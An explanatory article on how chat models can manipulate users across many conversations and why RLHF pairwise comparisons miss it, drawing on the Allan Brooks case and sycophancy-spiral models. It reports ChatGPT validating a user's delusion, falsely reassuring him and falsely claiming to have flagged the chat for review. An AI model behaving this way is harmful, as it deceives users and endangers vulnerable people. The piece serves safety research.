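# Manipulation that builds up over many conversations, and why comparing single responses does not catch it

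## How chat models learn from judgements, and what manipulation means here

Chat models are language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that developers have trained to hold conversations with people. *Cumulative influence* is a change in someone's beliefs, preferences or reliance on a chat model that many of its replies produce together and none produces alone. Much of it is welcome, since people learn languages and mathematics this way. AI safety researchers study the unwelcome part because developers train chat models largely on judgements of single replies, but any harm may come from the whole series of conversations.

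The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, is one of the best documented. The New York Times analysed more than 3,000 pages of his chat history from May 2025 in a story that also ran as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks had used chatbots for a couple of years, for recipes, a worry about his dog's diet and advice during his divorce, and his trust in ChatGPT had grown. On 6 May he asked it to explain the number pi in simple terms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, described the early answers as straightforward and accurate. The tone changed when Brooks offered his own idea about physics and ChatGPT called it "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied "not even remotely crazy".

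Over 21 days and 300 hours, Brooks came to believe that he had found a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, skipped meals and neglected his work. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He stopped believing the theory only when he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance of it being true was near zero. He later told WAER (2026) that the experience was "the most traumatic thing in my life" and that he had had suicidal thoughts.

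Many of the replies were flattering and some were plainly false. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that after Brooks had seen through the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Yet Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who read parts of the chat for the newspaper, found the transcript itself "never that disturbing", though he thought the psychological harm was clear.

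The reporters also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages each and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. Gemini had been sceptical when given the whole story in a first message. This suggests that the conversation history sustained the delusion, although the test was informal and used only one man's chats. It is also unclear what Brooks would have come to believe without the chatbot. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic.

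### From a judgement to a trained model

A *turn* is one message, from the user or from the assistant. A *session* is one continuous conversation. A person may have many sessions, linked by the system's memory or by their own; ChatGPT had gained a memory that reaches across chats three months before Brooks asked about pi. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns, in one conversation or in a linked series. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that picks a reply given the conversation so far. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, set this out formally. With x for the user's messages and a for the replies (the letters differ from theirs), a trajectory is

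τ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, x_T, a_T)

and the history before reply number t is everything up to and including the message x_t.

Developers start from a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022:

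1. The developer takes a conversation history h. It may be a single question or dozens of turns, and it ends with a message from the user.
2. The current model writes two candidate replies, a and b.
3. A judge marks the better one. The judge may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another AI model. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually keeps only which reply won.
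4. The developer trains a *reward model* on these verdicts. This is typically a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score for a reply in its context.
5. The policy writes replies to a further set of histories, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the score is only a stand-in for what people want and a policy can push it too far.

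InstructGPT needed about 33,000 prompts for the fourth step and 31,000 for the fifth.

The link between verdicts and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b given history h) = sigmoid(r(h, a) − r(h, b))

P is the probability that a judge picks reply a over reply b after reading history h, and r(h, a) and r(h, b) are the reward model's scores for the two replies. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any score difference z into a number between 0 and 1. P is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when a leads by one point, and about 88 per cent when a leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(h, chosen) − r(h, rejected)).

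Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen reply is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the other one.

This recipe is now one of several parts of training. Leading developers run many rounds of training, and a growing share of it rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the same pairs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals were meant to measure at the time: whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users liked them. All of these signals rated a response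 to a prompt.

### One reply or a whole conversation

The *horizon* is the number of future turns that count when training rewards the policy for its present reply. In the usual form of RLHF, it is a single step. The policy is given a history from a dataset and writes one reply, and the episode ends once that reply is rewarded. As Lambert puts it, there are no state transitions, meaning that the reply does not determine what the user writes next. The policy therefore maximises the average of r(h, a) over the histories supplied by the dataset.

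When training covers a whole conversation, the policy instead maximises the average of g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T, where g_t is the value of what happens at reply t. The average is over trajectories that the policy has helped to produce. Its third reply now affects the user's fourth message, and so the rewards for everything afterwards. Someone has to write that fourth message, so this kind of training usually relies on simulated users.

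Comparisons of single replies can miss accumulated influence because each reply is scored on the conversation so far, not on what happens later. Annotators do work with conversations of many turns. According to Lambert, they normally judge only the reply to the last message; where they judge every reply, the conversation continues from the preferred one, and developers commonly split the result into separate training prompts. The reward model may take forty turns as input when it scores the forty-first, but the score does not depend on how the user fares at turn sixty. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in testing, between fixed transcripts and conversations in which the model's reply changes what comes next.

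### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation between people, and there is no agreed definition for AI systems either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the proposed definitions and found that they differ along four axes.

- **Incentive.** Changing the person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mental state would raise the system's reward in training.
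- **Intent.** One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident and implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one account, the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

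As a working definition, manipulation is influence that training rewards, that the system exerts systematically, that the person cannot recognise for what it is, and that leaves them worse off. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on this or any other combination, and each part has difficulties. An incentive is not enough, since a system may never learn to act on it. There is no agreed test for intent, but without it the definition would include a system that did something harmful once while trying out behaviours at random. Harm needs a baseline. The person's starting point is a poor one, because people change anyway, often for the better. The fairer baseline is how they would have changed without the system, but nobody can observe that in Brooks's case.

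Researchers disagree most visibly about covertness. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) goes further and bases its whole definition on covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but objects to tying the two too closely, since relying on covertness backfires in some cases. The hidden-objective definition looks too narrow for influence that accumulates, because a model could learn to flatter users just because flattery scored well, with no further objective to hide.

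Brooks's experience meets some of the four conditions more clearly than others. The harm is clear from his own account. The influence was covert at least in that he did not know chatbots tend to flatter, and when he tried to check, the chatbot falsely reassured him. An incentive is plausible, since Toner traces the flattery partly to training on people's ratings. Moore speculated that the cliffhangers in the chat came from optimising for engagement, but Andrea Vallone of OpenAI said the company optimises for people returning to the product, not for hours spent in it. Nobody has shown intent, even in the weak sense described above.

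### Gradual change that is not manipulation

The effects of teaching also build up over time. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to order mathematics exercises so that students improve. Training rewards it for changing what students believe over many steps, which it must do to be useful. It differs from manipulation because the students can know its purpose and ask for it. The means also matter. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which has open goals, offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. A proof taught over ten lessons meets these conditions in every lesson.

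Therapy can fail by leaving a person unchanged. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. A rule against changing anyone's preferences would lead to the same mistake.

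Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the influence does not settle whether it was manipulation either, because the influence may have produced their approval. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up content with her fast food and approves of the influence, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

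A workable test has to cover both whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand, knowing how it would come about, and whether they still endorse it once they have had some distance. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking users of recommender systems both questions. Brooks's case fails on both counts, though in the second week he might well have said that things were going very well. The same test can be applied to reliance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

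### Sycophancy, deception and attachment

Experiments on manipulation often measure related behaviours instead, because these are easier to observe. One is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of what is true or good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so the update's sycophancy does not explain his transcript.

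A single reply can be sycophantic without changing the user. For example, praise for a view the user already holds firmly may leave that view unchanged. Sycophancy becomes part of a manipulation when it changes what the user thinks or does, or keeps them in a belief they would otherwise have dropped.

*Deception* means intentionally causing someone to believe what one takes to be false. Both Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about recent crashes, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. A false statement is deception only if something like intent lies behind it, so ChatGPT's invented reports to OpenAI are hard to classify.

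*Attachment* is an emotional bond that a person forms with the system. It is a state of the user, whereas sycophancy is a trait of the model. Five days into the chat, Brooks named ChatGPT Lawrence. Such a bond can grow out of honest and kind replies, so it is evidence of manipulation only when combined with evidence about how it arose and whether it is good for the person.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, most of whom discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with a Google model that had a covert goal. They counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed. Even in these short conversations about a single topic, counting bad replies was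 a poor guide to their effect on the reader.

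## What a comparison of two responses leaves out

When a judge compares two replies, both follow the same conversation. Anything that has already gone wrong in that conversation counts equally against both, so it doesn't affect the verdict.

### The shared history cancels out

Suppose that a full score for a reply would include a cost f(h) that depends only on the history h, such as how far the user's beliefs have drifted from the truth by that point. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and

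[r(h, a) + f(h)] − [r(h, b) + f(h)] = r(h, a) − r(h, b)

The term f(h) can be any function of the history. It could be 0 for someone who has just asked about pi and −1000 for someone who has stopped eating, and the predicted verdicts would be the same. No number of comparisons can reveal f(h), so they never measure the state the policy has already brought the user to.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* and describe it as a well-known problem. In a second lemma they show that adding f(h) does not change the best policy in the usual one-step training either. Even the right f(h) would make no difference, because the policy does not choose its history. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt, which makes the scores less variable but removes the term altogether. A history in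 which the user is thriving then has the same average score as one in which the user has lost touch with reality.

The missing term, f(h), matters if a developer adds up reward-model scores over a whole conversation. Earlier replies shape later histories, so f(h) affects the total, but comparing replies to the same history does not determine f(h). Two reward models can rank every such pair of replies the same way and still differ on which of two conversations went better. Training on whole conversations therefore needs information that these comparisons cannot supply.

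### Judging before the consequences

The cancellation would do no harm if judges charged each reply for everything it went on to cause. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out this case. Let V(h) be the value of the best possible continuation from history h, and Q(h, a) the value of giving reply a and then continuing as well as possible. The optimal advantage of a reply is

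A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

A is zero for the best reply and negative for any other. V(h) depends only on the history, so it cancels just as f(h) does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contains the same step. But here the cancellation loses nothing. If the verdicts reflect A, the reward model learns A, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring reply at every turn is also the best policy for the whole conversation. That policy avoids leading the user into a bad state because the judges marked down each step on the way there.

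Knox and colleagues think people do judge roughly like this, and cite earlier work in which this account fitted human preferences better than the standard one. Their own experiments use small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences, where a program can calculate the value of every move. Nobody can do that for a chat, because it would mean predicting how this person will answer, what they will ask next week and whether they will show the idea to anyone else. A rater who read Allan Brooks's chat as far as "incredibly insightful" would have seen a curious man receiving a compliment, though within three weeks he had written to the National Security Agency.

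Standard training does not make up for judges' lack of foresight, because it has a one-step horizon. Knox and colleagues call that horizon "an unexplained decision" for systems that hold long conversations, though they grant that the method worked remarkably well. The case against comparing single responses therefore depends on how well judges foresee consequences, and their errors do not have to be large for the case to hold.

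### An illustration: nudges too small to detect

The numbers in this example are made up. A chatbot tilts its replies slightly towards a false belief, using a leading example in one reply and leaving out an objection in another. Each nudge lowers a reply's quality by 0.05 on the reward scale. Since sigmoid(0.05) is about 0.512, judges comparing a nudged reply with an otherwise identical one reject the nudged reply about 51.2 per cent of the time.

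The nudge is distinguishable from a coin toss only if the 95 per cent interval around the observed share excludes 50 per cent. With n comparisons, the interval extends about 0.98/√n to either side, which falls below the required 0.0125 at about 6,100 comparisons. Even then, the observed share will be too low to exclude 50 per cent about half the time. Detecting the nudge 80 per cent of the time takes about 12,600 comparisons.

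Suppose that each nudge raises the user's log-odds by 0.2. The log-odds of a belief held with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so 50 per cent corresponds to zero. The first nudge takes the user from 50 to 55 per cent, ten nudges take them to 88 per cent, and twenty to 98 per cent. If the chatbot had put the whole push into one reply, and the penalties had added up to 1.0, judges would have rejected that reply 73 per cent of the time, and fewer than 20 comparisons would have been enough to detect it.

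A reward model learns from the whole dataset, so it could learn to penalise a recognisable type of nudge without detecting each nudge separately. But a dataset with one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would contain 6,100 relevant pairs only if the two responses differed in that type of nudge in nearly a fifth of the comparisons.

More data would not help either, because the reward model would then learn, correctly, that a nudge lowers the reward by 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under the usual training objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. With β at 0.1, a reduction of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a nudge by about 0.61. A model that used to nudge in half of its replies would still do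 so in 38 per cent of them, and the user would receive the twentieth nudge around reply 53 instead of reply 40. If the nudge also pleased judges enough to add more than 0.05 to the reward, training would make it more common.

The example assumes that every nudge pushes in the same direction and is as effective as the last, and that the user hears nothing from anyone else. A proper model of how beliefs change has to relax all three assumptions.

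### Paid raters judge on someone else's behalf

A paid rater reads the transcript without knowing what the user believed beforehand, what they left unsaid or how they felt on reading the reply. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared users' ratings with those of outsiders in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. Crowd workers held 314 conversations of about ten turns with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated each one afterwards. For 96 of these conversations, three other workers were asked to rate the transcript as if they were the user.

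Users tended to like the conversation when they felt that the chatbot matched their way of speaking. Outside raters' judgments of that match had no clear relation to the users' judgments. In one chat about a move out west, the user gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outside raters gave it an average of 3.67. The outside raters also disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was below 0.25 on every question. Numaya and colleagues attribute this partly to taste and partly to length, since raters of a twenty-message conversation may each focus on different messages.

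Emotions are hard to read from outside too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five AI models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI models did better than the human raters on most emotions, so using AI judges might narrow the gap, but they were still often wrong. A long chat gives a rater more evidence than a post does, but a rater looking for manipulation has to detect a change in someone's private state, which is harder than naming an emotion.

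### Users judge after the influence has begun

Asking the user to judge replies avoids this problem, but earlier replies may already have changed the user's idea of a good one. If Brooks had been asked in his second week to rate a reply that doubted his theory, he would have rated it as someone who believed the theory. A reward model trained on such ratings learns preferences that the policy helped create.

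People tend to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, in both hypothetical cases and live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They first tested the models on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 per cent, the ordinary model 59.6 per cent, and a version told to agree even at the expense of the facts 8.7 per cent. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on their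 emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

However, users did not rate either of the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, and which version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. These experiments show that users will rate a model lower for disagreeing with them, but not that earlier replies had changed what users liked. Showing that would require ratings from people whom a chatbot already seems to have misled.

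### Ratings and disempowerment on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues had some ratings of this kind for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The researchers, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

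| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly treats the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
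| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, far more often than severe ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind.

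Reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation, as users sought validation, received it and built on it. The other two kinds mostly stayed level. The researchers could not link conversations by the same person, so these figures leave out anything that builds up across sessions.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80 per cent of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than that average.

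This evidence is weaker than it may sound. People who click these buttons are not typical users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because positive ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while flagged conversations became more common.

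Ratings were well below average when the transcript suggested that distorted actions or value judgements had actually occurred. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases. But ratings stayed above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to mark the conversation down for it. Asking for feedback after the consequences may therefore help more with regretted messages than with delusions.

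### Testing a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is another name for a reward model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations of several turns, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply. The user might present a dubious claim for validation, for example, or ask what to do.
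2. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to be as validating and directive as possible.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified every reply as disempowering or not.
4. The preference model picked the reply it scored highest out of N. A larger N puts more pressure on the model's preferences, much as longer training would.

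As N increased, the share of disempowering replies did not change much. The preference model did not favour disempowerment as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage it either. The prompts were artificial and selected to be difficult, and the researchers found the classifier noisy. Such a test could also miss a small penalty on each reply, like the 0.05 in the example above.

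In one of the published pairs, a user asks Claude to "just decide for me". The user has a report due, has not eaten and cannot concentrate. Both replies tell the user to eat and then return to the report. The reply that only gives orders scored 0.838, and the one that also hands the decision back scored −0.139. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the orders is about 73 per cent.

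The orders would do no obvious harm here. This gives some weight to an alternative reading that Sharma and colleagues offer, that the ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They do not regard deference as disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Anthropic also stresses in its summary of the research that these users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, which Claude then provided.

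The preference model may well have scored this one reply correctly, but the comparison contains no information about whether the same person would want to be told what to do every afternoon for a year. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. This argument is theoretical, since their data consist of single transcripts.

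### But judges can read the earlier turns

Comparing two responses to the same conversation cancels only the part of the score that depends on the history alone, so the score can still depend on how well a reply suits what came before. A reward model can learn that praise is worse after nine turns of praise, or that a user who mentions not sleeping needs a different answer. Judges can also catch an openly manipulative reply, such as one that makes the user feel guilty for logging off.

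This could have helped Brooks a lot. Each time he asked for a reality check, a judge who had the transcript could have preferred an honest answer. Training that rewards such answers can get a user out of a bad state, even though it never penalises the policy for leading them into it.

Comparing two replies can catch manipulation only if one reply is less manipulative than the other. Both usually come from the same model, and if both contain the same nudge, any penalty for it cancels, just as f(h) does. The judge also has to recognise the pattern, and a series of true but one-sided facts looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is missing.

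*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of replies, such as wordiness, correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models but at −0.12 with human preferences. A reward model that relies on such features may give little weight to something that happened thirty turns earlier.

A judge comparing two responses may be given only today's conversation, while the user also remembers last week's. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

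## How small influences add up: a model of a user and a chatbot

The earlier illustration of undetectable nudges assumed that every nudge pushed the same way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot whose only goal is to agree with the user, and its nudges still come to push the same way. The simulated user follows the rules of probability exactly, so the results show what can happen under those rules, but not how often it happens to people.

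### One round of conversation

The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. One answer is true, and the bot need not know which. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70 per cent of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws a number of relevant facts, two in the simulations. They are like the day's headlines: a study finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
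3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability π it gives whatever report most raises the user's confidence in the opinion they have just stated, and it may make the report up. Otherwise it is impartial, which means that it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule and starts the next round from there.

The letter π is only a label for the rate of sycophancy and has nothing to do with circles. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

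new odds of the false answer = old odds × P(report if the false answer is right) / P(report if it is wrong)

In the main version of the model, the user assumes the bot is impartial and uses the probabilities that an impartial bot would produce.

A *delusional spiral* is a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer grows. It is *catastrophic* if that confidence reaches at least 1 − ε before round T. Chandra and colleagues set ε at 1 per cent and T at 100. The threshold stands for the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

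### From 50 to 99 per cent in twelve messages

A report that favours the false answer has probability 3/5 if that answer is right and 2/5 if it is wrong. A trusting user therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 on hearing it, and divides them by 1.5 on hearing a report that favours the truth. Only the difference between the two counts matters. For a user who starts undecided, after n more reports for the false answer than against it,

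odds of the false answer = 1.5ⁿ

One such report raises the user's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. Five raise it to 88 per cent, eleven to 98.9 per cent and twelve to 99.2 per cent. No single report stands out, since each carries only as much weight as the word of a witness who is right three times in five.

The reports tend to favour the same answer because the user's belief affects what the user says next. An impartial bot gives reports that favour the false answer 40 per cent of the time, whatever the user thinks. A bot that always validates gives them as often as the user voices the false answer, which is half the time at first and 69 per cent of the time once reports for the false answer lead by two. Chance early in the conversation therefore decides much of the outcome. In the model, a user whose first stated opinion happens to be the false one reaches 99 per cent confidence in it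 in 74 per cent of conversations with such a bot.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with users who started undecided. Catastrophic spirals were rare with an impartial bot, but some occurred because a run of misleading facts can come up by chance. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of the conversations. A bot that always validates the user passes on no information about the world, so the user is as likely to become certain of one answer as of the other.

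To check whether false reports in general caused some of this, Chandra and colleagues ran a second bot that also made things up with probability π, but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every π above zero. At π = 1 its reports are equivalent to fair coin tosses, which would bring a trusting user to 99 per cent confidence in the false answer in about 23 per cent of 100-round conversations. The difference between 23 and 50 per cent comes from the first bot's agreement with the user.

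Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50-round conversations and counted only users still deluded at the end. The rate was 44.5 per cent at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1.

### How true statements can mislead

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would solve the problem. Their bot could report only true facts but still chose which one to mention. Spirals were less common with this bot, but their rate still increased with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

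For a trusting user who starts undecided, the rates can also be calculated directly from the model's rules. The table gives the chance of reaching 99 per cent confidence in the false answer with no limit on the number of rounds. The chances are somewhat lower over 100 rounds.

| Sycophancy rate π | Bot may invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
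| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

When the user voices the false answer, the truthful bot can support it unless both of its facts point to the true one, so it can do this 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, of the time. When the user voices the true answer, the bot has to contradict it only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16 per cent of the time. An undecided user voices each answer equally often, so on average 40 per cent of the bot's reports favour the false answer, the same share as from an impartial bot. Once the user leans towards one answer, the reports become biased towards it, and by the time the user is nearly sure of the false answer, 64 per cent of the reports confirm it.

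After a confirming report, the user multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.5, mistakenly assuming that the bot picked the fact at random. But a bot that always looks for confirmation would probably have found some either way, with probability 0.84 if the false answer were right and 0.64 if it were wrong. The user should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.31. After a contradicting report, the user should divide the odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because such a report means the bot found no confirming fact.

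The benefit of truthfulness in the table depends heavily on the bot having only two facts to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten facts, a truthful bot could find one that supports the false answer 99.4 per cent of the time, and it would mislead a trusting user nearly as often as a bot that made things up. On most subjects people argue about, a chatbot has far more than ten true facts available.

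A fact-checker would pass every reply from the truthful bot, even in conversations that leave the user nearly certain of something false. Most tests of sycophancy have a similar gap. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage one-sided emotional bonds, notes that sycophancy benchmarks mostly cover a single turn. A single-turn test might estimate π, but it could not show how π affects someone over a hundred turns.

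Looking for an intention to persuade would not help either, because the bot has no preferred answer. The same rule leads one user into error and another to the truth.

### A user who knows that the bot may flatter

The second remedy was to inform the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports but not how often it does so. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, then update their beliefs about both the question and the bot after each report.

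Chandra and colleagues found far fewer spirals among informed users. When the bot could make things up, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to recognise. When the bot could report only true facts, the rate was significantly higher from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that could make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

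These effects are necessarily small. If an undecided user has the right model of the bot, including the right range of possible values for π, Bayes' rule limits the average chance of ever becoming 99 per cent confident in a falsehood to 1 in 99, and an impartial bot already produces a rate of 0.8 per cent. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a slight increase can be statistically significant. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases are small in some cases but argue that they still matter when a billion people use chatbots. Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users were deluded at any π, but ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting and did not count users who recovered by round 50.

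The phrase "Even in Ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title therefore needs a qualification, because the high rates apply to a user who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. Dropping that assumption prevents nearly all false certainty in the model, but it does not make a sycophantic bot useful. When π is high, the informed user discounts almost everything the bot says and stays near 50 per cent.

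A warning label would not give real people this much protection, because the model's informed user knows the bot's exact strategy and can calculate what follows from each report. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. They also cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

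### What depends on the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the user's starting belief. With a bot that always validates and may make things up, a user who begins at 60 per cent confidence in the false answer becomes nearly certain of it 74 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 10 per cent for a user who begins at 31 per cent, and to below 0.1 per cent for one who begins at 12 per cent. In the model, a doubtful user mostly voices doubt, and the bot agrees with it. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates in all their simulations without changing the comparisons between them. But the low rates for doubtful users are awkward for a model of delusions, which are usually beliefs that the person would have thought very unlikely at the start.

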